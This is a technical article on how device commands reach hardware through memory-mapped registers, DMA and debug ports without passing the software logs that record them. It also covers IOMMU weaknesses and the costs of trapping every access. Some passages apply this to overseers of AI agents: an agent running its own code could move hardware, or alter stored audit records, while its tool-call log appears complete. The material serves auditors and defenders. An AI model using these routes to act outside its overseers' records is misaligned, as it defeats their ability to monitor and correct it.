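# Hardware Paths Around Software Logs: Device Registers, Direct Memory Access and Debug Ports

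## How a command reaches a device, and where it is recorded

A command can reach a motor, a radio or a network card through memory-mapped device registers, direct memory access or a debug port without passing through the software that usually records it. Computers log the calls an application makes, the requests an operating system handles and the settings a driver applies. These logs all describe what programs requested, but a device acts on the numbers that arrive in its registers, and the same number has the same effect whichever route it takes.

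The difference matters to people who have to vouch for a machine, such as an engineer certifying a drone or an investigator determining after an accident which command moved the arm. They need to know which routes exist on that machine, which leave a record, and which have been closed. For most other purposes the difference does not matter, because ordinary programs go through the operating system and leave their traces there.

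An *actuation command* is an instruction that makes a device change something outside the computer, for example by turning a motor or sending a packet. A *device register* is a small storage cell in a device, and writing to it makes the device act.

### One command, from request to pulse

Suppose an AI agent operates a small camera mount, and its next step is to centre the camera. A servo turns the mount. It is a motor with a controller that holds the shaft at a given angle, which it receives as a train of electrical pulses on a single wire. In the usual hobby servo, a pulse arrives every 20 milliseconds and its width sets the angle. A width of about 1.5 ms centres the shaft, and widths of about 1 ms and 2 ms turn it to opposite ends of its travel, though these figures vary somewhat between makes.

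The agent's output is a tool call, a structured message that names a function and its arguments, such as a command to set the servo to 90 degrees. A tool interface receives the message and passes it to an application, which converts 90 degrees to a 1.5 ms pulse. The application has no direct access to the hardware that makes the pulses, so it requests the pulse through a system call, a controlled entry into the kernel (the core of the operating system).

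The Linux kernel documentation's *Pulse Width Modulation (PWM) interface* describes how a program on Linux can make the request by writing a period and a duty cycle, both in nanoseconds, to two files. For the servo, the period is 20,000,000 and the duty cycle is 1,500,000. The kernel passes these values to the driver, the code that operates this kind of timer, and the driver converts them from nanoseconds to timer counts.

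A timer of this kind is a counter with a few registers around it. In the design of STMicroelectronics, a maker of microcontrollers, an auto-reload register sets the length of the count and a capture-compare register controls the output channel. Let the counter advance once every microsecond and start again after 20,000 ticks. (The register actually holds 19,999, because counting begins at zero.) The output is high while the counter is below the compare value, here 1,500, and low for the rest. The arithmetic is short:

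- period: 20,000 × 1 µs = 20 ms, or 50 pulses a second
- pulse width: 1,500 × 1 µs = 1.5 ms
- share of the period with the output high: 1,500 / 20,000 = 7.5%

From here on the timer makes the pulses by itself, and the processor can do something else. To move the camera, the program only has to change the number in the compare register. Setting it to 2,000 lengthens the pulse to 2 ms, or 10% of the period, and the shaft turns to the end of its travel. The change takes a single store instruction, the same kind a program uses to put a value into a variable. It may take effect a little late, because STMicroelectronics provides a preload register that can hold the new value until the next update event, which comes every 20 ms in this set-up.

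Everything above the store instruction, from the language model down to the driver, contributes a number and an address. Much of the command's meaning is lost on the way. The board's designer decides whether a PWM output feeds a fan, a lamp or a motor, so a driver's record of "1,500,000 ns" does not show that a camera turned.

Such a record also doesn't show exactly what the hardware did. A Linux program can query the state of the output, but it gets back the setting it last requested. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the driver may have had to use a slightly different setting, and callers currently have no way to find out which. Callers also shouldn't rely on the output's level after disabling it, according to the same page, because some drivers cannot produce the inactive level. A log entry that reads "servo output off" therefore shows only that somebody requested that the output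 be off.

### Who may write to the register

In *memory-mapped I/O* (MMIO), a chip's designers give device registers memory addresses, so an ordinary store instruction can command a device. A store to a timer's register, for example, changes the timer's pulse instead of a cell of memory. In the unmanned vehicles that Khan, Kim and colleagues study in *M2MON*, the main chip reaches sensors, radios and motors either through registers in its memory map or through an external bus that is also in the map.

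To command the servo, code therefore needs permission to store to one address. On a computer that runs Linux, privilege levels and memory protection determine which code has that permission. The kernel runs in a privileged processor mode and applications in an unprivileged one, and only privileged code can change the protection settings. These settings include the page tables, which translate each program's addresses into hardware addresses, block by block, and record whether the program may read or write each block. The processor's memory management unit (MMU) applies them to every access. If no entry in a program's page table leads to the timer, the program cannot store to it. An attempt causes a fault, and the kernel takes over.

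The kernel can also add such an entry for a program, which then drives the device with plain stores. *Secure Memory Management on Modern Hardware* (Achermann, Hossle and colleagues, 2020) describes the process for a file mapped into a program's memory. The kernel checks the program's rights when it requests the mapping and writes the result into the page table. The MMU then enforces that entry without involving the kernel in each read or write. The same applies to mapped device registers, so an audit of system calls records the mapping but none of the stores that follow, though there may be thousands. The permission is also coarse, because it covers a whole block of memory. With 4 KiB blocks, a common size, the program gets access to up to 1,024 four-byte registers at once, however few it needs.

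Many small chips have no page tables, only a simpler memory protection unit that blocks off ranges of addresses, and the software does not always use it. Khan and colleagues note that on embedded systems the real-time operating system and the applications often run together in privileged mode, because switching between modes takes time. On a chip set up like that, any task can bypass the driver and write directly to any register, and a log in the driver records only the commands that go through it.

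### Routes that need no program

A processor core has carried out every store described so far. But a core is only one kind of *bus master*, any component that can start reads and writes on the system's internal connections.

Devices can be bus masters too. In *direct memory access* (DMA), a device reads or writes memory itself, without the processor executing an instruction for each transfer. Network cards and disks depend on DMA, since a processor that copied every byte would have little time for anything else. DMA is also useful for small devices. In the servo example, a program could store a table of compare values in memory and have a DMA controller copy the next one into the timer at each period. The camera would then sweep from side to side without further action by the program. The program commanded the sweep in a sense, but once the sweep starts, the camera's position depends on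 the values in the table, and therefore on anyone or anything that can write to it.

The processor's page tables do not apply to these transfers. Achermann and colleagues write that the MMU alone cannot protect memory on a modern machine because many accesses bypass it. The *IOMMU* is hardware that translates and checks the memory addresses used by devices, as the MMU does for programs. Its protection depends on how it is configured. The published vulnerabilities that Achermann and colleagues classify include cases in which the system gave a device access to too large a range of memory, and cases in which DMA could reach the IOMMU's own control registers.

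They also note that modern machines contain several units that translate addresses, so the same number can refer to different cells depending on which component issued it. An address may also change on its way, after it has passed a check. A log that records only the address, without which component used it and where along its path it was recorded, may not identify the register that received the write.

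The last route is the *debug port*, a connection through which an outside tool can halt a chip and read or write its memory and registers. Developers rely on it to inspect a program that has crashed or to load software onto an empty chip. The same tool can write 2,000 to the compare register while every program on the chip is halted. Manufacturers offer ways to lock the port, but how well the locks work varies by chip.

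### Seven places to keep a record

A *log point* is a place in the chain from program to device where a record is made. The servo's chain has at least seven possible log points. Five are in software: the tool interface, the application, the audit of system calls, the driver, and, on machines that have one, the *hypervisor*, which is software beneath the operating system that controls which memory and devices the operating system can reach. The other two are hardware monitors, one on the internal bus in front of the timer and one on the wire to the servo.

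The table sets them against the routes. "Set-up" means the steps that prepare a transfer before the device starts it.

| Log point | Normal call | Register mapped into a program | DMA | Debug port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | The request: 90 degrees | At most, the call that started the program | At most, the call that led to the set-up | Nothing |
| Application log | Angle and pulse width | Whatever the program's author chose to log | Set-up, if the application did it and logs it | Nothing |
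| System-call audit | The call; its value only if the audit copies it | The mapping; none of the stores | Set-up calls; none of the transfers | Nothing |
| Driver log | Period and duty cycle as requested | None of the stores | Set-up, if this driver did it | Nothing |
| Hypervisor | The store, if the hypervisor intercepts that block of addresses | The store, on the same condition | Set-up, if intercepted; transfers that the IOMMU refuses and reports | Nothing |
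| Bus monitor | Address and value | Address and value | Address and value | Address and value, if the port's writes cross that part of the bus |
| Wire monitor | Pulse width | Pulse width | Pulse width | Pulse width |

The entries assume that each log point works and that nobody has interfered with the software around it, which is optimistic. A debug tool, or a DMA transfer to the wrong place, can alter the application's memory as easily as the timer's register. If either changes the angle after the application logs it but before the application calls the kernel, the upper rows show an ordinary request for 90 degrees, but the camera swings to the end of its travel. An investigator with only the application log would conclude that the servo was broken.

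Records lower in the table cover more routes but contain less about what a command was for. A bus monitor in the right place catches all four routes, but it records only an address, the value 1,500 and perhaps the identity of the bus master. Its record doesn't show that the command involved a camera or who wanted the picture. The tool-call log includes the command's purpose but covers far fewer routes.

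An auditor will therefore want to compare records from both ends. A request for 90 degrees should produce a pulse of 1.5 ms. If the wire carries a 2 ms pulse and no request accounts for it, either a command came by another route or some software in between has a fault. The comparison can't show which of these happened, but it does show that the upper log is incomplete or wrong, which nobody could learn from that log alone. Recording and comparing both ends is easy for a servo with one wire and fifty pulses a second, but it is a serious engineering project for a network card that sends millions of packets.

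People who oversee an AI agent through a log of its actions are reading the top row. An agent that can only send tool calls cannot use the paths in the other columns unless one of its tools opens them. If the agent can run its own code on the machine, and that code can reach a mapped register, a DMA controller or a debug tool, the log may list every call correctly and still omit what the motor did.

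### A log records, a gate refuses

Recording a command at any of the seven log points does not stop it. A *gate* is a component that must approve a command before the command reaches the device. A page table without an entry for the timer is a gate, but it leaves no record unless the kernel also logs the fault. A bus monitor that only listens is a log. The same hardware can often do both jobs, which may be why people confuse them. The difference is clear when the device moves something, because the log of a 2 ms pulse arrives with the pulse, when the arm is already moving.

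A gate at the register could refuse any compare value above, say, 1,800, or limit how fast the value changes. But it has the same limited information as a log there, so it cannot enforce a rule like "do not film the neighbours", because the value 1,500 does not indicate where the neighbours live. Rules of that sort have to be applied at a higher layer, where the meaning of the request is still available, so they miss commands that enter below that layer.

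A second weakness of logs is where they are stored. Suppose the system-call audit keeps its newest records in a memory buffer and copies them to disk every few seconds. If the network card can write to that buffer by DMA, whoever controls the card's internal software can change or delete a record without involving any program on the processor. A debug tool can do the same, and a faulty device can do it without anyone intending it. Every bus master that can write to the buffer therefore belongs to the log's *trusted computing base*, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold. A gap in such a log may mean that nothing happened or that records were erased, and a reader cannot tell which from the log alone.

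In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder considered systems that record a breach instead of preventing it. A strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet does this, because a thief can get the papers but the owner will find the cabinet broken. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this approach worked poorly for computers, where damage is usually not physical and a clever attacker can undo the internal records of it.

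System builders can partly protect log records by sending each one immediately to another machine with append-only storage, or by keeping the log buffer in memory that the IOMMU prevents devices from accessing. They can also chain the records with checksums and store the latest checksum elsewhere, so that later changes can be detected. These measures do not help if a record was altered before it was secured, and they cannot supply a record of a command that never passed a log point.

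### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Computer security settled on its standard for a good gate early. Around 1970 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and its planners worried about the legitimate user who writes a program to take the machine over. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a *reference monitor* as the defence: something that checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of what that program may do. Devices were in the definition from the start, and the sample table of permissions in the study has a column for them. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

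- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness somebody can assure.

A reference monitor is a check that is always invoked, that nobody can tamper with and that is small enough to verify. The first requirement is the hardest to meet for devices. Anderson concludes from it that if the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

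He applies this to a Honeywell computer of the day. A bounds register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. This resembled a reference monitor, but the check was not always invoked, because programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended. If the operating system itself is counted as the check, then the check ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, states that the check must cover the operating system as well as the users' programs.

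The same reasoning largely applies to hardware. Like that operating system, a DMA device acts unchecked if no IOMMU checks its transfers. Its internal software therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base, even though the people who certify the machine may never have seen it.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder turned the demand into a general design principle called *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. For a device, this means checking every access by every route. They explicitly included start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and this part of the principle applies to a good deal of hardware. A debug port is a maintenance tool, and a device may be able to transfer data during start-up, before the operating system has set up the IOMMU.

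They also wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and they distrusted designs that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check. A page-table entry is such a remembered result. The kernel decides once that a program may access the timer's registers, and that decision stands until the kernel removes the entry, even if the reason for it no longer holds. Nearly every modern computer works this way anyway, because a software check on each store would be very slow. The MMU does check each store against the entry, so page tables can fairly be said to mediate every access by a program. But the MMU checks only the address and the kind of access, not the value being written. If a program is allowed to write to the compare register, it can write 1,500 or 2,000, and the MMU will permit either.

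Anderson's scheme explicitly assumes that the hardware works properly and that the system and its terminals have adequate physical protection. An Air Force computing centre in 1972 could reasonably rely on guards for that protection. A camera mount on a pole or a drone in a field has no computer room around it, and someone may be able to reach the contacts of its debug port by removing a few screws.

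## Linux programs that drive devices directly

On many servers, an ordinary program drives the network card through mapped registers. A system-call audit can record the mapping but none of the stores that follow. Administrators set up this arrangement on purpose.

Linux has two facilities for this, the older of which is Userspace I/O (UIO). In *The Userspace I/O HOWTO*, Koch (2006) considered a full kernel driver overkill for many devices, which need only a way to handle an interrupt and access to the device's memory. His example was industrial I/O cards, which factories use to read sensors and switch machinery, so UIO's intended uses included controlling actuators from the start. With UIO, a developer writes one small kernel module and puts the rest of the driver in a normal program, where, as Koch points out, a bug won't crash the kernel.

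The newer facility, VFIO, adds IOMMU protection. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page describes it as a safe way for programs without special privileges to drive a device, with a footnote on the word "safe". Virtual machines often use VFIO, as do programs built with DPDK (the Data Plane Development Kit), a set of open-source libraries whose network drivers run inside the application. DPDK's *Linux Drivers* recommends VFIO in all cases and calls UIO "inherently unsafe" because it lacks IOMMU protection.

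### From the device file to the store

With a PCI card, the standard kind of expansion card in a PC or server, and the current VFIO interface, the steps are these:

1. An administrator detaches the card from its kernel driver and binds it to `vfio-pci`, VFIO's module for PCI devices. This takes root, the account with full privileges.
2. The program opens the card's device file, for instance `/dev/vfio/devices/vfio0`. The open file gives no access to the card yet.
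3. The program binds the file to an IOMMU context and so claims control of the card's DMA.
4. The program picks out part of its own memory, and the kernel enters that part in the IOMMU's tables so that the card can read and write there.
5. The program asks where the card's registers are and calls `mmap`. The kernel adds the register pages to the program's page table.
6. The program stores a value to one of those addresses, and the card acts on it.

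Many programs still use an older VFIO interface, which the kernel developers intend to retire. It requires a different order of calls but produces the same mapping. UIO is simpler. In Koch's guide in the Linux kernel documentation, the program opens `/dev/uio0` and calls `mmap` to map the device's registers. It reads from the same file to wait for an interrupt.

To send frames, a DPDK program writes them into its own memory, along with a short description of each. It then notifies the network card that they are ready by writing to a device register called a *doorbell*, and the card fetches the frames by DMA. The program can send a whole batch of frames with one write to the doorbell.

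### What the audit log and the tracers record

The Linux audit system compares each system call with a list of rules and logs the calls that match. A configuration posted in a mailing-list thread, *Linux audit performance impact*, has rules only for `open` and `close`. On a machine with those rules, the log could show that a program opened a VFIO device file, but it would not include the mapping.

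Even with a rule for every call in the set-up, the log omits some details. The standard entry for a call holds only its first four arguments, as plain numbers. Many VFIO requests pass a structure in memory, and for these the log has the structure's address but not its contents. The offset that selects a group of registers is the sixth argument of `mmap`, so the standard entry leaves it out.

eBPF does better here. It is a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel at chosen points, and according to Red Hat (2026) these can be almost anywhere in the kernel, at very low overhead. A probe on the same calls can read the structures and the offset.

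| Event | Audit log, with a rule for the call | eBPF probe on the call |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator binds the card | A write to a control file | Also the text written |
| Program opens the device file | Path, program, user, time | The same |
| Program claims DMA and offers memory | Request number and an address | Also which memory, and how much |
| Program maps the registers | Length, access rights, file descriptor | Also the offset |
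| Program stores to a register | Nothing | Nothing |
| Card fetches work by DMA | Nothing | Nothing |
| Program unmaps the registers | The call | The call |

Tracing tools can detect stores in two limited cases. The kernel sometimes delays filling in a page-table entry until the program first touches the page, so a tracer that watches page faults can detect that first access. eBPF can also place a probe on an instruction inside the program, including one that stores to a register. But the probe detects only an instruction that the operator has found beforehand, and the program can use a different instruction.

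Tools that monitor the normal path miss this traffic too. Red Hat's netstacklat, for example, uses eBPF to measure how long received packets wait in the kernel's network code before an application reads them. Packets that go directly to a DPDK program never enter that code, so netstacklat cannot time them. Profilers are not much help either. Brouer (2015), in *Network stack challenges at increasing speeds*, warned that even in the kernel's own drivers, the time a doorbell write takes doesn't show up at the write itself and is likely to appear at a later instruction in a profile.

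An investigator can still work out from the set-up records when the program could command the card. That period starts when the program maps the card's registers and ends when it unmaps them or exits. Closing the device file does not end the period, because the mapping remains in place.

### Why designers accept the missing records

The reason is speed. Rizzo (2012), in *Revisiting network I/O APIs*, works out the time available on a 10 Gb/s Ethernet link:

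- smallest frame: 64 bytes, or 512 bits
- gap and preamble around it: 160 bits
- time on the wire: 672 bits / 10 Gb/s = 67.2 ns, or 14.88 million frames a second

Brouer calculates that 67.2 ns is about 201 cycles on a 3 GHz processor. One read that missed the processor's caches took 32 ns on his machine, so two such reads take nearly all of the 67.2 ns allowed for a frame. On a similar processor, a system call took 41.85 ns with auditing off and 75.34 ns with it on, so a single audited call exceeds the limit before the program has done anything with the frame.

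System calls are also too slow for this on newer processors. In an Oracle engineering post, one of the simplest system calls took 191 ns under one version of Oracle's kernel and 217 ns under the next, on an Intel Skylake-X machine with 37 audit rules. Oracle's fixes saved about 30 ns. More than three of the smallest frames would pass during a 217 ns call. In these tests, the audit system only checked its rules and found nothing to log.

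Storage would also be a problem. If each frame produced a 200-byte text record, the log would grow by about 3 GB a second, while the link carries only 1.25 GB a second.

A logged call for every small frame is therefore too slow, but the kernel can stay involved if each call handles many frames. In Rizzo's own system, netmap, a program fills a shared area of memory with frames and then makes one system call for the whole batch. The kernel validates the entries, passes them to the card and writes the doorbell itself. Rizzo's traffic generator reached the full 14.88 million frames a second on one core running at a third of the processor's top clock speed. With a batch of 32 frames, even Oracle's 217 ns call adds less than 7 ns a frame.

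The log would then have only one entry per batch, but an auditor could still tell when a program was sending. Larger frames also leave more time for a call per frame. At 10 Gb/s, the largest standard frames take 1,230 ns each, so a 217 ns call would fit, but at 100 Gb/s they take only 123 ns, which is too short.

### Deciding who gets the device

Nothing checks the commands a program sends once it has the device, so access has to be controlled mainly when the device is handed over. On Linux, this control starts with file permissions. In the Linux kernel documentation's example, root owns the device file, and nobody else can open it until an administrator changes the owner. Once the new owner has opened the file and bound it to an IOMMU context, the device is fully accessible.

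The permission can also cover more than one device. An IOMMU can isolate devices from each other only if it can tell which device made each transfer, and some hardware hides this. For example, transfers from devices behind an older kind of bridge all appear to come from the bridge. Linux therefore sorts devices into *IOMMU groups*, the smallest sets that it can isolate from the rest of the machine, and allows each group one owner for DMA. If a motor controller and a camera share a group, an administrator can't safely give them to two separate programs. Anyone planning such a machine should check the groups before choosing the slots.

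According to the footnote on "safe", some devices have internal connections between their functions, and the kernel can put the connected functions in one group. Some devices offer a second route to their configuration settings through their registers. The kernel cannot block this route, although the IOMMU should still confine the device's DMA.

VFIO also has a mode for machines without an IOMMU, in which the device's DMA goes unchecked. An administrator has to enable it through a setting with "unsafe" in its name, and the device files it creates have names that begin with "noiommu", so an auditor can find them easily. UIO needs a closer look because setting it up for one network card can remove the IOMMU's protection from all the other devices. DPDK's instructions for binding a card to UIO are to turn the IOMMU off or set it to let transfers pass, using boot options that apply to the whole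 machine.

Programs can also reach device registers without UIO or VFIO. For example, the device file `/dev/mem` lets the root user access the machine's memory addresses, including those of device registers. One kernel build option blocks access to ordinary memory through `/dev/mem` but leaves registers reachable. A stricter option also blocks access to registers that a driver has claimed.

*Kernel lockdown*, a feature of Linux since version 5.4, goes further. It disables or restricts `/dev/mem` and direct access to the register areas of PCI cards, according to the Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*. When lockdown refuses a request, the kernel logs the name of the process and what it tried to use. According to Red Hat's *Lockdown* support note, lockdown turns on automatically when a machine starts with Secure Boot, which runs only signed code.

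But lockdown is meant to protect the kernel from modification, and a program that drives a network card through VFIO doesn't modify the kernel. The manual page's list of restrictions doesn't include VFIO, and DPDK's documentation recommends `vfio-pci` under Secure Boot because the kernel may disallow UIO there. A locked-down machine can therefore still run a program whose commands leave no record. Lockdown may even make such a program harder to monitor, because the list does include BPF and kprobes, which tracing tools depend on.

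### Trapping each access

A hypervisor can restore a check on register writes, without any change to the program, by a method called *trap-and-emulate*. It keeps its own page table beneath the operating system's and leaves out the page that holds the device's registers. When the program stores to a register, the processor faults and hands control to the hypervisor, which works out the address and the value and logs them. If the command is acceptable, the hypervisor writes the value to the register, moves the program past the store instruction and lets it continue.

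Simulators use the same mechanism. *High-Performance ARM-on-ARM Virtualization for Multicore SystemC-TLM-Based Virtual Platforms* (2025) describes one that runs a guest's code directly on the processor through KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. When the guest accesses a device register, KVM pauses it and returns control to the simulator, which passes the access to a software model of the device and then resumes the guest. A logger would replace the model with code that records the access and writes to the real device.

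Recent measurements indicate roughly how much time trapping adds, though none used exactly this arrangement. *Violet* (2026), a system that runs real-time operating systems as guests on RISC-V processors, traps the guest's accesses to some of the processor's control registers and completes them in software. Over 10,000 repetitions of each operation, with the first discarded, the trap added roughly 1,088 to 1,658 cycles to the accesses compared, or 1.1 to 1.7 µs at 1 GHz. Trapping an access to a device register would take somewhat longer, because the hypervisor must also reach the device.

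*Secure IVSHMEM* (2025) measured a longer trip, in which one virtual machine writes a 32-bit number to memory it shares with another and rings a doorbell to notify it. The round trip took 8.1 µs without security checks and 8.4 µs with them, after a one-time handshake of 150 µs. If checks are also a small part of the total time for device commands, a system that already traps commands to log them could run a simple check on each one without much more delay.

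### Is trapping too slow?

The table compares the measured delays with the time available, to address the usual objection that trapping every access takes too long. It includes a robot joint that receives a new command every 1 ms. The trap time is *Violet*'s upper figure, assuming a 1 GHz clock, and the 8.4 µs trip serves as a pessimistic case.

| Cost of one check | One smallest frame (67.2 ns) | Batch of 32 frames (2.15 µs) | Joint command (1 ms) |
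|---|---|---|---|
| Audited system call, 217 ns | 3.2 times the budget | 10% | 0.02% |
| Trap, 1.66 µs | 25 times the budget | 77% | 0.17% |
| Trip between virtual machines, 8.4 µs | 125 times the budget | 3.9 times the budget | 0.84% |

For a network card that sends small frames one by one, the objection holds by a wide margin. Faster processors would not change this, because links get faster too. The objection is weaker if the hypervisor traps only one doorbell per batch. With 256 frames in a batch, the trap takes about 10% of the time, which some operators might accept. But a trapped doorbell indicates only that work is waiting. To log the frames, the hypervisor would have to read them from the program's memory. It would also have to copy them to memory the program cannot access, to ensure that the card sends the frames that were checked.

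For the joint, the objection fails on average processor time, because even the pessimistic case uses less than 1% of one core. The time grows with the number of register accesses, and a command may need several. An arm with seven joints and four accesses per command would cause 28 traps every millisecond. Those would take 46 µs at *Violet*'s figure, or 235 µs at 8.4 µs each, which is nearly a quarter of a core. Reads trap too, because the hypervisor traps the whole page, so a driver that checks a status register in a tight loop would trap on every check.

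The objection is stronger when applied to the slowest traps. *CXDVirt* (2026) examines delays in an emulator that uses KVM to imitate a solid-state drive attached as memory. One cause it lists is competition for the host's processor, which creates gaps between leaving the virtual machine and resuming it. The paper calls these gaps unavoidable. It also cites earlier studies that found extreme delays in a small share of cases. If a trap usually takes 2 µs but occasionally takes 2 ms, the long delay barely changes the average, but it makes the joint miss its next command. Reserving a core for the virtual machine should help, and *Secure IVSHMEM* pinned its virtual machines to their own cores to reduce interference. An engineer would still have to measure the worst case on the machine itself, under load, before letting it move an arm.

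Most slow actuators can be logged with less overhead if their registers are not mapped into the program's memory at all. A kernel driver can instead check and log each command with about the overhead of a system call. VFIO also lets a program read and write registers through calls on the device file, so a driver that offered only those calls, without the mapping, would make every access visible to the kernel. The standard audit record would show which register the program wrote to but omit the buffer containing the value, so the driver or an eBPF probe would have to log the value. These methods all depend on a trustworthy kernel. Trap-and-emulate is useful when the kernel may not be trustworthy or when nobody can change the software.

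Even then, the hypervisor's log will not contain writes that another device makes to the joint's registers by DMA, because those writes cause no page fault on any core.

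## Device access to memory on PCs, and the IOMMU

A device that can write to a joint's registers by DMA can usually write to ordinary memory too. It can then alter a log's stored records, or change a command after software has checked and logged it.

Suppose a PC receives angles for a robot joint over the network. The network card writes each packet into a buffer in memory. A control program reads the angle from the buffer, checks that it is below 120 degrees, logs it, and then reads the buffer again to get the angle it sends to the joint. If the card can still write to the buffer, it can replace 90 degrees with 170 between the two reads. The log then shows 90 while the joint turns to 170. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Either a faulty or a hostile card can cause it.

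An IOMMU prevents this, and also protects the stored records, if it limits each device to its own buffers and cuts off access as soon as a transfer ends. PCs have only partly met these conditions.

### One protected transfer

In a PC, cards connect to the processor and memory through PCI Express (PCIe). Thunderbolt extends PCIe outside the case over a cable, and Thunderbolt 3 uses the same USB-C socket as many chargers and displays. The IOMMU sits between these devices and memory. Both Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, in *Thunderclap*, and Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues, in *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability*, describe how it handles a transfer. For a packet that arrives from the network, the steps are roughly these:

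1. The driver sets aside a buffer and asks the kernel to map it for the card.
2. The kernel chooses an address for the card to use, called an *I/O virtual address*, and adds an entry to the card's page table. The entry gives the real address of the page and states whether the card may read it, write it or both.
3. The driver puts the I/O virtual address in a list that the card reads, and notifies the card.
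4. When the packet arrives, the card sends a write request. The request contains the I/O virtual address, the data and a 16-bit number that identifies the card.
5. The IOMMU uses that number to find the card's page table and looks up the page. If the entry permits the write, the data goes to memory. If not, the IOMMU refuses the request and can report a fault.
6. The card signals that it has finished, and the driver asks the kernel to unmap the buffer. The kernel withdraws the entry.

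Looking up a page in the table can take several memory reads, so the IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small cache. In step 6 the kernel therefore also has to make the IOMMU discard its cached translation. Until the IOMMU does so, the card can keep using the old permission.

The identity in step 4 is not fully reliable, because the card supplies the number, and Markettos and colleagues cite earlier researchers who forged one. The IOMMU also leaves an auditor little to read, since it can report the requests it refuses but keeps no list of those it allows. It checks only the address and direction of a transfer, not the data. Two devices may also exchange data along a path that bypasses the IOMMU.

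### Too much memory, for too long

The IOMMU gives permission by the page, and buffers rarely fill one. The usual limit for an Ethernet packet is 1,500 bytes:

- page: 4,096 bytes
- packet buffer: 1,500 bytes
- other memory the card can reach: 4,096 − 1,500 = 2,596 bytes, or 63% of the page

The risk depends on what the kernel puts in the other 2,596 bytes of the page. On a Linux desktop that Markettos and colleagues examined, the network driver used 2 KiB buffers, and the kernel allocated the other half of the page to whichever of its components next requested memory. If that half holds the buffer for audit records, a network card with permission to deliver one packet can also rewrite those records.

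A device can also keep its access to a buffer after the kernel unmaps it, because the IOMMU caches translations. Under *strict invalidation*, the kernel makes the IOMMU discard the cached translation as part of unmapping the buffer. Under *deferred invalidation*, the kernel queues the request and clears the whole queue later. According to Rajapaksha and colleagues, Linux defers by default on Intel and AMD systems, and clears the queue after 256 requests or 10 ms, whichever comes first.

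The delay is longest on machines with little network traffic. A 200 Gb/s link at full load carries 256 full-size packets in about 16 µs, so if one core handles them all and each has its own mapping, the queue fills almost at once. A PC that receives one joint command every millisecond collects only ten requests in 10 ms, so it always waits for the timer. During that wait, the card may keep access to the buffers of up to ten commands that the software has already checked.

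The kernel may also reuse the memory for something else before the old permission expires. Rajapaksha and colleagues showed on an emulated PC that this could let a network card read data that belonged to a disk.

The IOMMU provides this protection only if the operating system turns it on. Even then, the machine is unprotected if the operating system maps nearly all of memory for every device.

### The Thunderclap study

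Apple turned the IOMMU on by default in 2012, with macOS 10.8.2, and it blocked the DMA attacks then in circulation, which used simple devices that searched memory for something useful. Many researchers concluded that the IOMMU had solved the problem, but Markettos and colleagues doubted this because a real device gets far more access than one that only probes memory. At a security conference in 2019, they presented tests with a device that behaved like a real one.

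Their test platform imitated a network card by running a software model of a common Intel card on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. The model came from QEMU, an open-source emulator. The FPGA connected to the test machine through PCIe or Thunderbolt. The operating system loaded its normal driver and exchanged ordinary traffic with the card, so it gave the card every permission a genuine one would get. The researchers could then add hostile behaviour to the model and observe what those permissions allowed. They also designed versions in the shape of a docking station, a projector and a laptop charger, which people borrow without much thought.

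They tested nine machines. If a system could use the IOMMU to restrict devices but left it off, they switched it on before testing, so in several cases the last column of the table shows better protection than users had.

| System | IOMMU on by default? | What the card could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, 10 Home and Pro | Not used | All memory |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | No; used only by an optional security feature | Nearly all memory, except a small protected container |
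| macOS 10.10 to 10.13 | Yes | Memory mapped for any device |
| FreeBSD 11, TrueOS 10.3 | No | Pages mapped for the card, with other kernel data on them |
| Ubuntu 16.04, Fedora 25, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1 | No | The same; on some machines, all memory |

Even with the IOMMU on, the card could read traffic from unrelated connections, including decrypted VPN traffic. On macOS and FreeBSD, it could take control of the whole machine. On Linux, an optional PCIe feature that lets devices translate addresses themselves could let the card bypass the IOMMU entirely.

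Red Hat's system left the IOMMU off even though it had passed a formal security evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. In one version of the macOS test, so many requests were refused that IOMMU faults filled the system log, but macOS had no software to act on them.

Markettos and colleagues had been working with the vendors since 2016. In macOS 10.12.4, Apple closed the specific route to taking control of the machine. Microsoft introduced Kernel DMA Protection in Windows 10 version 1803, though older laptops needed new firmware to use it. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Struck by a Thunderbolt*, the researchers' own summary, adds that the Windows feature at first covered Thunderbolt devices but not PCIe cards. Intel contributed changes to Linux 5.0 that turned on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt ports and disabled the address-translation feature. The FreeBSD Project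 replied that it did not undertake to defend against malicious peripherals, but it asked for the paper.

Watson (2025), one of the study's authors, reports in the lecture *Thunderclap* that the work also led to changes in the specification of USB4, a later USB standard that can carry PCIe. The lecture also lists new places where DMA has appeared, such as phones and SD cards.

### Bounce buffers

After the study, Linux also gained *bounce buffers* for untrusted devices, which are separate areas of memory that the kernel uses to exchange data with a device. To send a packet, the kernel copies it to the bounce buffer and lets the device read the copy. To receive one, the kernel lets the device write to the bounce buffer, then copies the packet to the driver's own buffer. The device never has access to the page that holds the driver's buffer, so other data on that page is no longer exposed to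 it.

The copy also helps with late changes if the kernel copies a command out of the bounce buffer before checking it, because anything the card writes afterwards doesn't affect the copy. If the kernel checks the command first, the card can still change it before it is copied. *DAMN*, a 2018 design for protecting network traffic, uses the same idea and lets the device keep its ability to change the data until the kernel reads it. For a motor command, the practical rule is to copy it once to memory the device cannot reach, then check, log and execute that copy.

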